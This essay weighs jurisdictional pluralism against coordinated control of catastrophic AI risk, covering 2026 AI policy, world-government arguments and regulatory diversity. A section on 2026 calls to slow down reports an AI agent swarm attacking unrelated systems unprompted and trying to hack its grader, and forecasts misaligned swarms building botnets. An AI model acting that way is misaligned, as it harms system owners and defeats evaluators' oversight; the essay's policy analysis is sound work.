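# Jurisdictional pluralism versus coordinated control of catastrophic AI risk

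## The two dangers and where AI coordination stands

Jurisdictional pluralism means a world with many independent jurisdictions, none of which can dictate to all the others. Coordinated control means rules on dangerous AI that either bind every jurisdiction able to host it or are enforced on those jurisdictions by others. People who worry about tyranny tend to value pluralism, and people who worry about AI disasters tend to want coordinated control. Quite a few people worry about both, but each aim makes the other harder to achieve.

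Suppose a state bans training runs in which an AI system designs its own successor and no human checks the result. A company there rents a data centre in a second state, which has no such ban, moves forty engineers and starts the run. Now suppose a journalist in the first state faces prison for what she has written about its president. She moves to the second state too, and like the company, she does so because her government's orders have no force there. If other states want to stop the company, they need some way to overrule the second state within its own borders. Whoever controls that power ten years later may also use it against the journalist.

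On paper, a rule against a kind of AI training needn't affect anyone's right to travel. Whether that stays true depends on who enforces the rule, what tools they use, and whom they can later use those tools against. Most of the disagreement is about these questions.

### Terms

A *jurisdiction* is a territory or body with the power to make and enforce its own law, usually a state such as France. *Exit* means leaving a jurisdiction's authority, by moving out, as the journalist did, or by becoming independent, as Estonia did when it left the Soviet Union in 1991. *Permanent rule* is a political order that the people living under it can no longer remove, reform or escape. An example would be a world dictatorship policed by machines, where no army could mutiny and refugees would have nowhere to go.

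*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but is now far behind. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in arithmetic operations. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that misused or uncontrolled AI causes irreversible harm on a global scale. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with a model's help would count, but bad legal advice from a chatbot would not.

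An *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people outside the jurisdiction that decides on it. Suppose the second state has eight million inhabitants, about a thousandth of the world's population, and a disaster would harm everyone equally. A government that counts only its own residents would then count about a thousandth of the expected harm but all of the rent, wages and tax, so even an honest and competent government could let the company in. *Regulatory arbitrage* is moving or restructuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. The company did this by moving, but it could also have stayed at home and split its training run into two halves, each just below the size at which the ban applies.

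Pluralism helps against permanent rule because people can move to another jurisdiction, but it can make catastrophic AI risk worse through externalities and arbitrage. Neither kind of failure allows a second attempt, so the usual advice to try something and correct it later is of limited use.

### Cooperation, a global regulator and world government

Much of the argument goes wrong because people use "global governance" for very different arrangements. States cooperate when they agree to do or share something but each can still refuse. A hotline for reporting AI accidents is cooperation because either side can choose not to answer.

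A global regulator with limited powers does a specific job that states have given it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear material in states that have accepted inspection. It levies no taxes, commands no police and has no say in how those states run their courts. A world government, by contrast, would have authority over everyone on any subject and could enforce it with force, and states could not withdraw.

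American policy now distinguishes talks with China about AI from global governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accepts the talks but wrote in September 2026 that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. He also rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". His worry about what the talks may turn into has some merit, since a regulator can gain new powers through a series of emergencies. But that kind of drift takes identifiable steps (a treaty, a budget, inspectors, a right to punish), so we can check any proposal for them, and a telephone line involves none.

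The blurring also happens in the other direction. Once some states enforce a rule on a state that never signed it, they have gone beyond cooperation, even if the rule is narrow and they give it a friendly name.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently all this was fairly theoretical. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, named after the maker of ChatGPT and a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did a lot to change that. It involved a swarm of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

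Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. He does report similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at his own company. He fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He shows no calculation behind this forecast. But if he is even roughly right, a country that had banned such systems would get little protection from its ban, because a botnet hijacks computers wherever it can reach them.

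A July letter from staff at AI companies was one of the year's calls to slow AI down. Amodei's September essay added a plan. His second reason for it, after the incident, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He wants companies to "pace" development by taking enough time to align and safeguard their models and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, while training continues. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones behave. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

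The plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and look at how the company trains its models as well as at the finished product. Bank supervisors who sit inside banks are the precedent.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law frowns on rivals who agree to slow down together.
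3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators matter most for what follows, because a company's promise to go slowly is worth little if no outsider can see how fast it is going. Anthropic committed to using them at once, without waiting for competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and it outlines possible legislation. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development in general and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

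In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. By then, the third step had become more specific: coordination with China on safety while the United States maintains its export controls.

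None of the plan's three steps, as he lists them, deals specifically with the problem in the opening case, where a small third country decides to host what the others restrict. Embedded evaluators go only where a company invites them, an agreement among companies in democracies covers only the companies that join it, and talks with China cover only China.

The White House took up part of the same agenda at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six firms had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) listed Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the meeting, and counted four layers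 of oversight in the commitments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine reported that the US government was considering giving it legal force. Even then it would be American law, and all six firms are American.

### The US–China dialogue

A worldwide rule on frontier AI needs at least the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, at a round in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round in November,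 and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the American one on all these points.

The two sides left open nearly everything that would make the channel work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. 玉渊谭天, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, its preview of the November round, that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, and with what information. They would also settle what happens to a side that fails to report, which would make reporting an obligation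 rather than a courtesy.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

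It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a separate session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or inside the trade talks as they did in September. Abiri argued that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

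Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent reported something firmer, an agreement that humans must stay involved in military decisions. But in his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations, which is a much smaller promise. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of an agreement on either. So for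 now, the evidence for the military pledge is the American side's description of it. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

### What binds whom

No worldwide rule binds developers of frontier AI. The Accord is a promise by six American firms. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators applies only to Anthropic, and only for as long as the company keeps to it. The dialogue and the incident channel are arrangements between two governments, with no published penalty for silence, and they place no duty on any company.

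Binding law exists, but individual jurisdictions make it. The EU AI Act applies to companies that want access to the European market. American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened them again to cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent compute. This was the only legally binding measure on AI that either government took that week, and the US imposed it unilaterally on China, the other party to the dialogue.

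So the company in the opening case would break no international rule by moving, but it might still run into trouble if it needed American chips or European customers.

There are three main positions on what to do about this. Supporters of a global halt want a treaty under which no state may build AI far beyond human ability, or allow anyone else to build it, until there is good reason to think it is safe. Amodei and others would start with companies and governments in democracies, and include China to the extent that they can verify what it does. The Trump administration prefers competing national regimes, in which each country sets its own rules and governments warn each other of accidents. It has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, as Stan reported.

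China's stated position fits none of these neatly. In September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough as a framework for global AI governance. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

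## How independent jurisdictions guard against permanent rule

The journalist in the opening case escaped because a second state existed and let her in. Refuge is the most familiar protection that pluralism gives people against their rulers, but there are three others. Rulers may behave better because they fear losing people and capital. Outside examples can show subjects that another way of life is possible. Rival powers may resist a tyranny or outlast it. It helps to distinguish refuge, pressure, example and rivalry because each can fail while the others still work.

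### How the four channels work

Refuge mainly helps the person who leaves. It may even help the ruler, since those who leave are often the people who would have led the opposition. Still, communist governments heavily restricted travel abroad, as the economist Bryan Caplan notes in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They presumably did so because departures harmed them. Under a world government there would be nowhere to go. One of the law professor Ilya Somin's main objections to such a government, in a Cato Institute essay, is that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" against it.

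Governments face pressure from people who might leave as well as from those who do. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protesting "voice", and he traced the political history of both in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). In the eighteenth century, more wealth took forms that its owners could move abroad before a king could seize it, and Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed this as a restraint on arbitrary rule and taxation. Hirschman also argued that capital flight now makes needed reforms harder. The same pressure that discourages a government from confiscating wealth also discourages it from taxing the rich to build schools.

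Caplan focuses on the power of example. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Caplan thinks this attitude changed mainly because the regimes existed alongside freer ones. Senior officials were especially likely to see foreign countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can shield its future leaders from this influence by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that foreign states can remove it at little risk to themselves.

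He grants that authoritarian regimes, which monopolise politics without trying to remake human nature, face a much milder form of this dilemma. Many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so a trip abroad doesn't shake their officials much. This is a gap in the argument, because permanent rule needn't be totalitarian.

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of rival states ending a dictatorship. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only defeat in war removed his party from power. Caplan believes that Hitler would have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Rival states therefore can't be relied on to remove tyrants who are less aggressive abroad, such as Stalin and Mao, who both died in office.

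Leaving and protesting can also work at the same time, although people had mostly experienced them as alternatives. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight to the West and growing demonstrations together brought down the East German regime in 1989. East Germans had an unusual advantage, though, in a rich neighbour that spoke their language and treated them as its own citizens.

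### Kant, Rawls and Caplan on a world state

Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states to a single "universal monarchy", even though he thought that separate states always risk war. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls wrote that he followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes this passage from Rawls.

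Neither argument extends to permanent rule. An empire with constant civil wars is dreadful, but its subjects keep breaking it up, and Kant's despotism also eventually collapses.

Scholars disagree about what Kant objected to. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he kept a world federation with coercive powers as an ideal and opposed only forcing states into it. If the strongest states could force others to join, they would set the terms and might destroy rights that people already had at home. She thinks Rawls relied on Kant to avoid discussing a federation at all.

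Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant feared a world state even if states founded it voluntarily. On this reading, world politics would be too remote from people's lives for them to keep watching it, and the rulers would have no competitors. Kant held that a state needs wealth to be powerful and that enterprise declines without freedom, so rivalry between states forces rulers to leave their subjects some freedom. Whoever is right about Kant, we can ask whether rivalry would still have this effect in an economy run by machines.

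Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime covering the whole world could be permanent. Past totalitarian regimes never solved the problem of succession, because outside influences kept turning potential heirs into reformers. A world regime would face no outside influences, and it could stagnate safely because no competitor could overtake it. A handful of totalitarian states, like the three superpowers in George Orwell's *1984*, might be almost as durable. Secession would threaten them, since a new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

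Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall. He admits that these estimates involve guesswork. The 0.1% figure is also less informative than it seems, because a world government can hardly emerge while the number of independent countries stays the same. The 25% figure is more informative, and implies that he would expect most world states to avoid lasting totalitarianism. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

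The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years, spread evenly, comes to about 0.5% per century. The two estimates are close, though neither is based on much evidence.

Caplan expects that any world government would arise gradually and democratically. States might tire of negotiating separate environmental treaties and sign a single broad one. They would then create a global agency and press the remaining states to join. Because environmental rules affect the whole economy, the agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. His best precedent is the European Union. But Britain left in 2020 under the EU's own treaties, so integration can be reversed where members keep a right to leave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested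 to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's system of separate states does. Caplan answered that a democratic world government could still decay, and that no free countries would then be left outside it.

### How advanced AI could weaken each channel

Surveillance most directly threatens refuge, because a government that can follow every phone, face and payment can stop a dissident before she reaches the border. In 2008, Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, since they were already stable as long as their leaders stayed committed. He saw the threat to them in officials who hid their doubts, and thought brain scans or genetic screening might one day expose them. AI that reads everything an official has ever written looks like a cheaper way to expose them. Such a system might have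 kept Mikhail Gorbachev from becoming Soviet leader.

It would also weaken the power of example. AI might go further by removing the need for heirs. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who directs an AI system to pursue his goals after his death and gives it control of the army and the police. Error correction of the kind that protects digital files could keep those goals constant, and no foreign visit would then change the AI successor's goals. If AI can also do research, an isolated state might no longer fall behind for lack of foreign ideas.

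The pressure Kant describes depends on rulers needing their people. If machines produce the wealth, that pressure ends, because a ruler can be rich and mighty without leaving anyone free, and would lose little if engineers emigrated. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues cite a similar argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need human labour, thought and consent. As AI replaces these, strikes, consumer choice and votes may all lose force. Owners of chips and power plants would keep some leverage, but they couldn't easily leave, because a running data centre is hard to move.

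The same study surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. Those who assessed the concentration of power gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions, and 11% if they take pragmatic ones. However, the study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of permanent rule.

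A ruler who relies on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to shoot, but automated police and armies would refuse only if someone had built them to. 80,000 Hours thinks AI-powered forces could also make one country stronger than the rest of the world combined, in which case it might be able to control other countries through threats alone.

Technology can also help a ruler's opponents. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. How evenly AI spreads matters most for rivalry between states, because a ruler with an automated army still faces a threat from neighbours who have one too.

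### From the first AGI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how AI could end pluralism without anyone planning a world state. Forethought is a research organisation, and it published the note as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. The argument goes like this:

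1. One project builds AGI before anyone else and manages to align it, meaning that the system does what its builders specify.
2. The builders have to choose what to specify. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over any later change to the rules. The board then controls the AGI and the systems that the project builds next.
3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, far beyond human ability, soon follows. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
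4. The project's lead becomes decisive. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
5. The project now decides what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but only if it chose to.

Step 1 assumes that alignment works. If it doesn't, the AI might take over instead of the board. Steps 3 and 4 require an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough, and stays concentrated in one project that can do without outside suppliers. Other powers must also fail to stop it in time. Forethought claims only that we cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. Amodei's report that AI systems now help build their successors lends some support to the assumption about speed, but not to the one about concentration.

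In 2008, Caplan rejected a similar scenario of Bostrom's because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough. This is a fair objection if the explosion takes years, but even a complete leak may come too late if it takes weeks.

The risk of permanent rule also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and seize control. A state is harder to stop, but other countries could press it to share the model by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chipmaking. A coalition of states would be even harder to resist, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and face fewer adversaries. Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies, on governance terms it proposes,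 because the members could resist a partner that turned authoritarian.

### The arithmetic of shared risk

The more independent jurisdictions there are, the less likely it is that all of them fall under lasting tyranny. If each of *n* jurisdictions does so with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them do is *p*^*n*. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 5, that is about 0.03%.

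Now suppose that, with probability *c*, a single event determines the outcome for every jurisdiction, and that otherwise their outcomes are independent. The probability that all fall is then *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*. With *c* = 0.1, this is about 2%, more than sixty times the probability under full independence, although each jurisdiction is no more likely to fall than before.

| Number of jurisdictions | All fall, if independent | All fall, if a tenth of the risk is common |
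|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

The first few jurisdictions make a large difference, but after about five, nearly all the remaining risk is the common risk. Splitting the world into two hundred states would not bring the chance below 2%, but halving *c* would cut it to about 1%.

The falls of different countries can be correlated for several reasons. Governments may buy the AI that runs their ministries and police from the same few suppliers, so one hidden backdoor could give someone access to all of them. Rulers also imitate each other, and soon buy methods of control that have worked in other countries. Liberation spreads too, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point. Conquest is worse than the formula suggests, because each country that falls gives the conqueror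 more strength against the next. The danger therefore depends greatly on whether the first to fall is a small country like Luxembourg or a powerful one like the United States.

A global safety regime could also become a common cause if whoever captured it could control every member. In this example, each percentage point it added to *c* would raise the chance that everyone falls by about 0.2 points.

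### Where the protection fails

A world of many jurisdictions may still contain many tyrannies, or only tyrannies. According to 80,000 Hours, the research institute V-Dem classifies about half of the world's countries as autocracies. Two hundred dictatorships that return each other's dissidents would offer no refuge and no example of a freer society. But they could still be rivals, and a reformer might come to power in any one of them. Pluralism is therefore less valuable if many countries are tyrannies, but that does not show that one ruler would be safer.

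Exit also requires a country willing to take people in. Kant held that strangers have a right to visit a foreign country without meeting hostility, but may settle only if the inhabitants agree. Most people who want to leave a country today face the same condition, and it is usually harder for the poor to meet, so refuge fails them first. The other channels depend less on open borders, since capital can move when people can't, and people can learn of an example abroad without leaving home.

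The most serious objection is that pluralism can destroy itself. If independent states race to build AGI and Forethought's assumptions hold, the winner may end everyone else's independence. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours a world of many AI powers, concedes that such a world faces a continuous risk of takeover attempts. It also warns that rivals may strike first if they merely think one project is about to take over.

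One reply is that rivals can prevent permanent rule on their own by spying on, copying, and threatening whoever is ahead. That has partly worked with nuclear weapons, but those took years to build, and a small arsenal was enough to deter a large one. Superintelligence may not take years to build, and a weaker system may not be enough to deter a stronger one.

Another argument is that states can agree to limit the race while remaining independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls the choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. It also cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who proposes a system of mutual restraints without a hierarchy. On this view, a ban on seeking decisive superiority would protect pluralism much as competition law protects a market.

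Such a ban still needs an enforcer, and the enforcer's power over every state adds to the common risk. Suppose that an unchecked race has a 5% chance of ending in one state's permanent rule, and that an enforcement body would prevent this. In the example above, a body that raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 2 percentage points to the chance that everyone falls, and would be worth having. One that raised *c* to 0.4 would add about 6 points and do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the states that set up such a body can affect them by deciding what it may inspect, whom it may punish, and whether anyone can take its powers away.

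## How differing rules expose a regulator's mistakes

A global regulator could do great harm even if nobody ever captured it, because it could simply be wrong. If every country follows the same rule, a mistake in that rule reaches everyone, and no country has done anything different that might reveal the mistake. Independent jurisdictions can correct mistakes in the following way:

1. They adopt different rules for the same activity.
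2. The rules lead to different results.
3. Other jurisdictions notice the difference and work out whether the rules caused it.
4. They copy the rules that worked and avoid the ones that didn't.

Suppose one country lets chatbots renew prescriptions and its neighbour forbids it. If dangerous drug errors rise over the next two years in the permissive country but not next door, the neighbour will probably keep its ban. If they fall, it has a reason to lift the ban.

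Differing rules help expose and correct a regulator's mistakes only under certain conditions. The harm has to stay in the country that took the risk, and the results have to appear before every other country has made the same choice. Countries must be able to undo the mistake, and regulators must be free, politically as well as legally, to act on what they learn. Medicines meet these conditions fairly well, banks less well, and some kinds of AI may not meet them at all.

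### Thalidomide and slow approvals

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. The drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children.

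An American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960 for permission to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the FDA never approved the application. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 affected children in the United States and more than 2,500 in Germany. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number at about 5,000 in West Germany, which had no effective drug law at the time. The American cases occurred because the company had already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for trials.

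Kelsey could be cautious partly because less cautious countries had already allowed thalidomide to be sold. She had noticed reports of the drug's adverse effects in Germany, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

The studies that proved thalidomide caused birth defects, summarised in a University of Pittsburgh lecture, compared people within one country rather than contrasting America with Germany. In Germany, 34 of 50 mothers of children with birth deformities had taken the drug, against 2 of 90 mothers in a control group. In Sydney, 14 of 41 babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy had limb defects (34%), against 0.24% of more than 21,000 other babies. Researchers could have found the cause in a world with a single drug regulator, as long as some mothers hadn't taken the drug. America's refusal to approve thalidomide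 mainly reduced the number of victims.

International comparison did more to expose the opposite mistake, delaying useful drugs. In 1962, after the disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that over the following decade, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag*, a later update, found that Britain was still ahead by 1.9 years on average between 1983 and 1987. Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached America five years after Britain. Econlib cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because of the delay.

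Because Britain was more permissive, its patients also suffered more harm from new drugs, though this was a small part of all the harm that drugs caused. Still, researchers could hardly have learned what American patients lost through the delay from American hospital records alone, because those patients had not taken the missing drugs. Researchers can study the victims when a regulator approves something dangerous, but when it refuses something useful, the best evidence is often in a country that allowed it.

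### How the Basel rules made banks alike

The law professor Roberta Romano argues that harmonised rules helped to turn an American mortgage problem into the global financial crisis of 2008. Since 1988, the Basel Accords have set common standards for how much capital international banks must hold. Capital here is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Before the crisis, the standard was 8% of a bank's assets, but regulators first multiplied each asset by a risk weight. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, works through what this meant for an asset worth $1,000:

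| Asset worth $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Mortgage-backed security with a good credit rating | 20% | $16 |
| US government bond | 0% | $0 |

A mortgage-backed security pays its holder from the repayments on a large pool of home loans. A bank could hold $2,500 of these securities with the same $40 of capital it needed to hold one $1,000 mortgage. Banks everywhere therefore had the same strong reason to buy them.

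The low weight for mortgages was plausible in the 1980s, when banks mostly lent to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the pools contained subprime mortgages, which borrowers with poor credit could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave these securities the same high ratings as before, so the capital requirement didn't change. Banks had financed their purchases with very short-term loans. When more homeowners began to default, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing the loans. The banks then had to sell the securities at collapsing prices.

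Romano's main evidence is that banks held more of the securities on average than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did, and that banks' holdings were more concentrated in them. She infers that investors without the Basel incentive did not consider the securities a good investment. The large institutions that failed outside the United States were banks under Basel rules. Foreign banks had also sponsored $412 billion of the $714 billion in short-term dollar debt that commercial banks had issued through special vehicles, typically to buy such securities.

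This evidence is circumstantial. Banks also created these securities, so some of what they held was unsold stock. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most famous failures, were not commercial banks. The United States was only beginning to adopt the version of Basel that relied on credit ratings. American banks got the low weight for highly rated securities from a separate domestic rule, as Romano notes. So the evidence that low capital requirements drew banks into these assets is better than the evidence that global harmonisation was to blame.

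In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (2012), the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner give two other reasons why banks become alike. A government is likely to rescue banks that fail together, and a manager who loses money alongside everyone else usually keeps his job. Romano accepts that banks may imitate each other without help from regulators, but replies that Basel showed them which assets to converge on. *Appreciating diversity* (Ghosh, 2012) also concludes that regulation made banks around the world more alike and more fragile.

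Romano's account also shows that freedom to differ isn't enough. American regulators could have raised the requirements for subprime mortgages on their own, and they already imposed a limit on borrowing that Basel did not require. They left the mortgage rules alone, partly because both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes. Another country might have acted sooner, but it would have had to reject the prevailing view as well as the international standard.

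Romano would keep the common standard but let countries depart from it under supervision. Under her proposal in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), a country proposes a departure and other members review it. If they approve it, they monitor its effect on the global financial system and withdraw permission if it makes a crisis more likely. A country might, for example, replace risk weights with a simple limit on borrowing, which would not favour mortgages over business loans. Other countries could then compare the results.

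Monitoring is the weak point of Romano's plan. She cites a survey that found ten definitions of systemic risk and thirty-one ways to measure it, and she doubts that any measure stays reliable for long. Reviewers who can't measure the risk will probably approve whatever looks familiar. Even if they learned little, her plan would still make it less likely that every bank follows the same strategy.

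Goodhart and Wagner prefer a single rule that pushes banks to differ from one another. It would require more capital from a bank whose profits or share price closely follow those of other banks. Common rules therefore don't always lead to similar behaviour. They are much more likely to do so when they favour one asset or method than when they leave the method open.

### Why jurisdictions learn too little from each other

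In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis called the American states laboratories, where one state could try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country". Lawyers and judges have since used his remark to defend state choices on subjects from assisted suicide to medical marijuana, as Cai and Treisman (2007) note in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, call the idea a mythology. Officials dislike risk and would rather let another state try something first, and many policy trials can't separate the policy's effect from other influences.

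*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models the waiting problem with two districts, which could equally be independent countries. Each district chooses a policy, represented by a point on a line, and likes a policy less the further it lies from the district's own ideal. Each then decides whether to experiment with its policy at a cost *k*. The experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and success makes the policy worth 1 more. Both districts see the results, and each then keeps its own policy or switches to the other's.

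Suppose *p* is 0.5, *k* is 0.3, and both districts want the same policy. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if the other district is already experimenting, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the first fails. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the district waits. Because both districts could use the extra success, its expected value to them together is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so they would be better off if both experimented, even though only one will.

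Districts can discourage this free-riding by trying policies that their neighbours wouldn't want to copy. In the model, they do so even when it means departing from the policy they like best. They would learn more by choosing more similar policies, because each could then use the other's successes. Districts that are more alike are more tempted to free-ride, so they choose experiments that differ more.

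A trial teaches other jurisdictions little if the policy or the place is too different from their own. This is true whatever the legislature's motive, though it's hard to think of a legislature that has knowingly passed a worse law to stop its neighbours from copying it.

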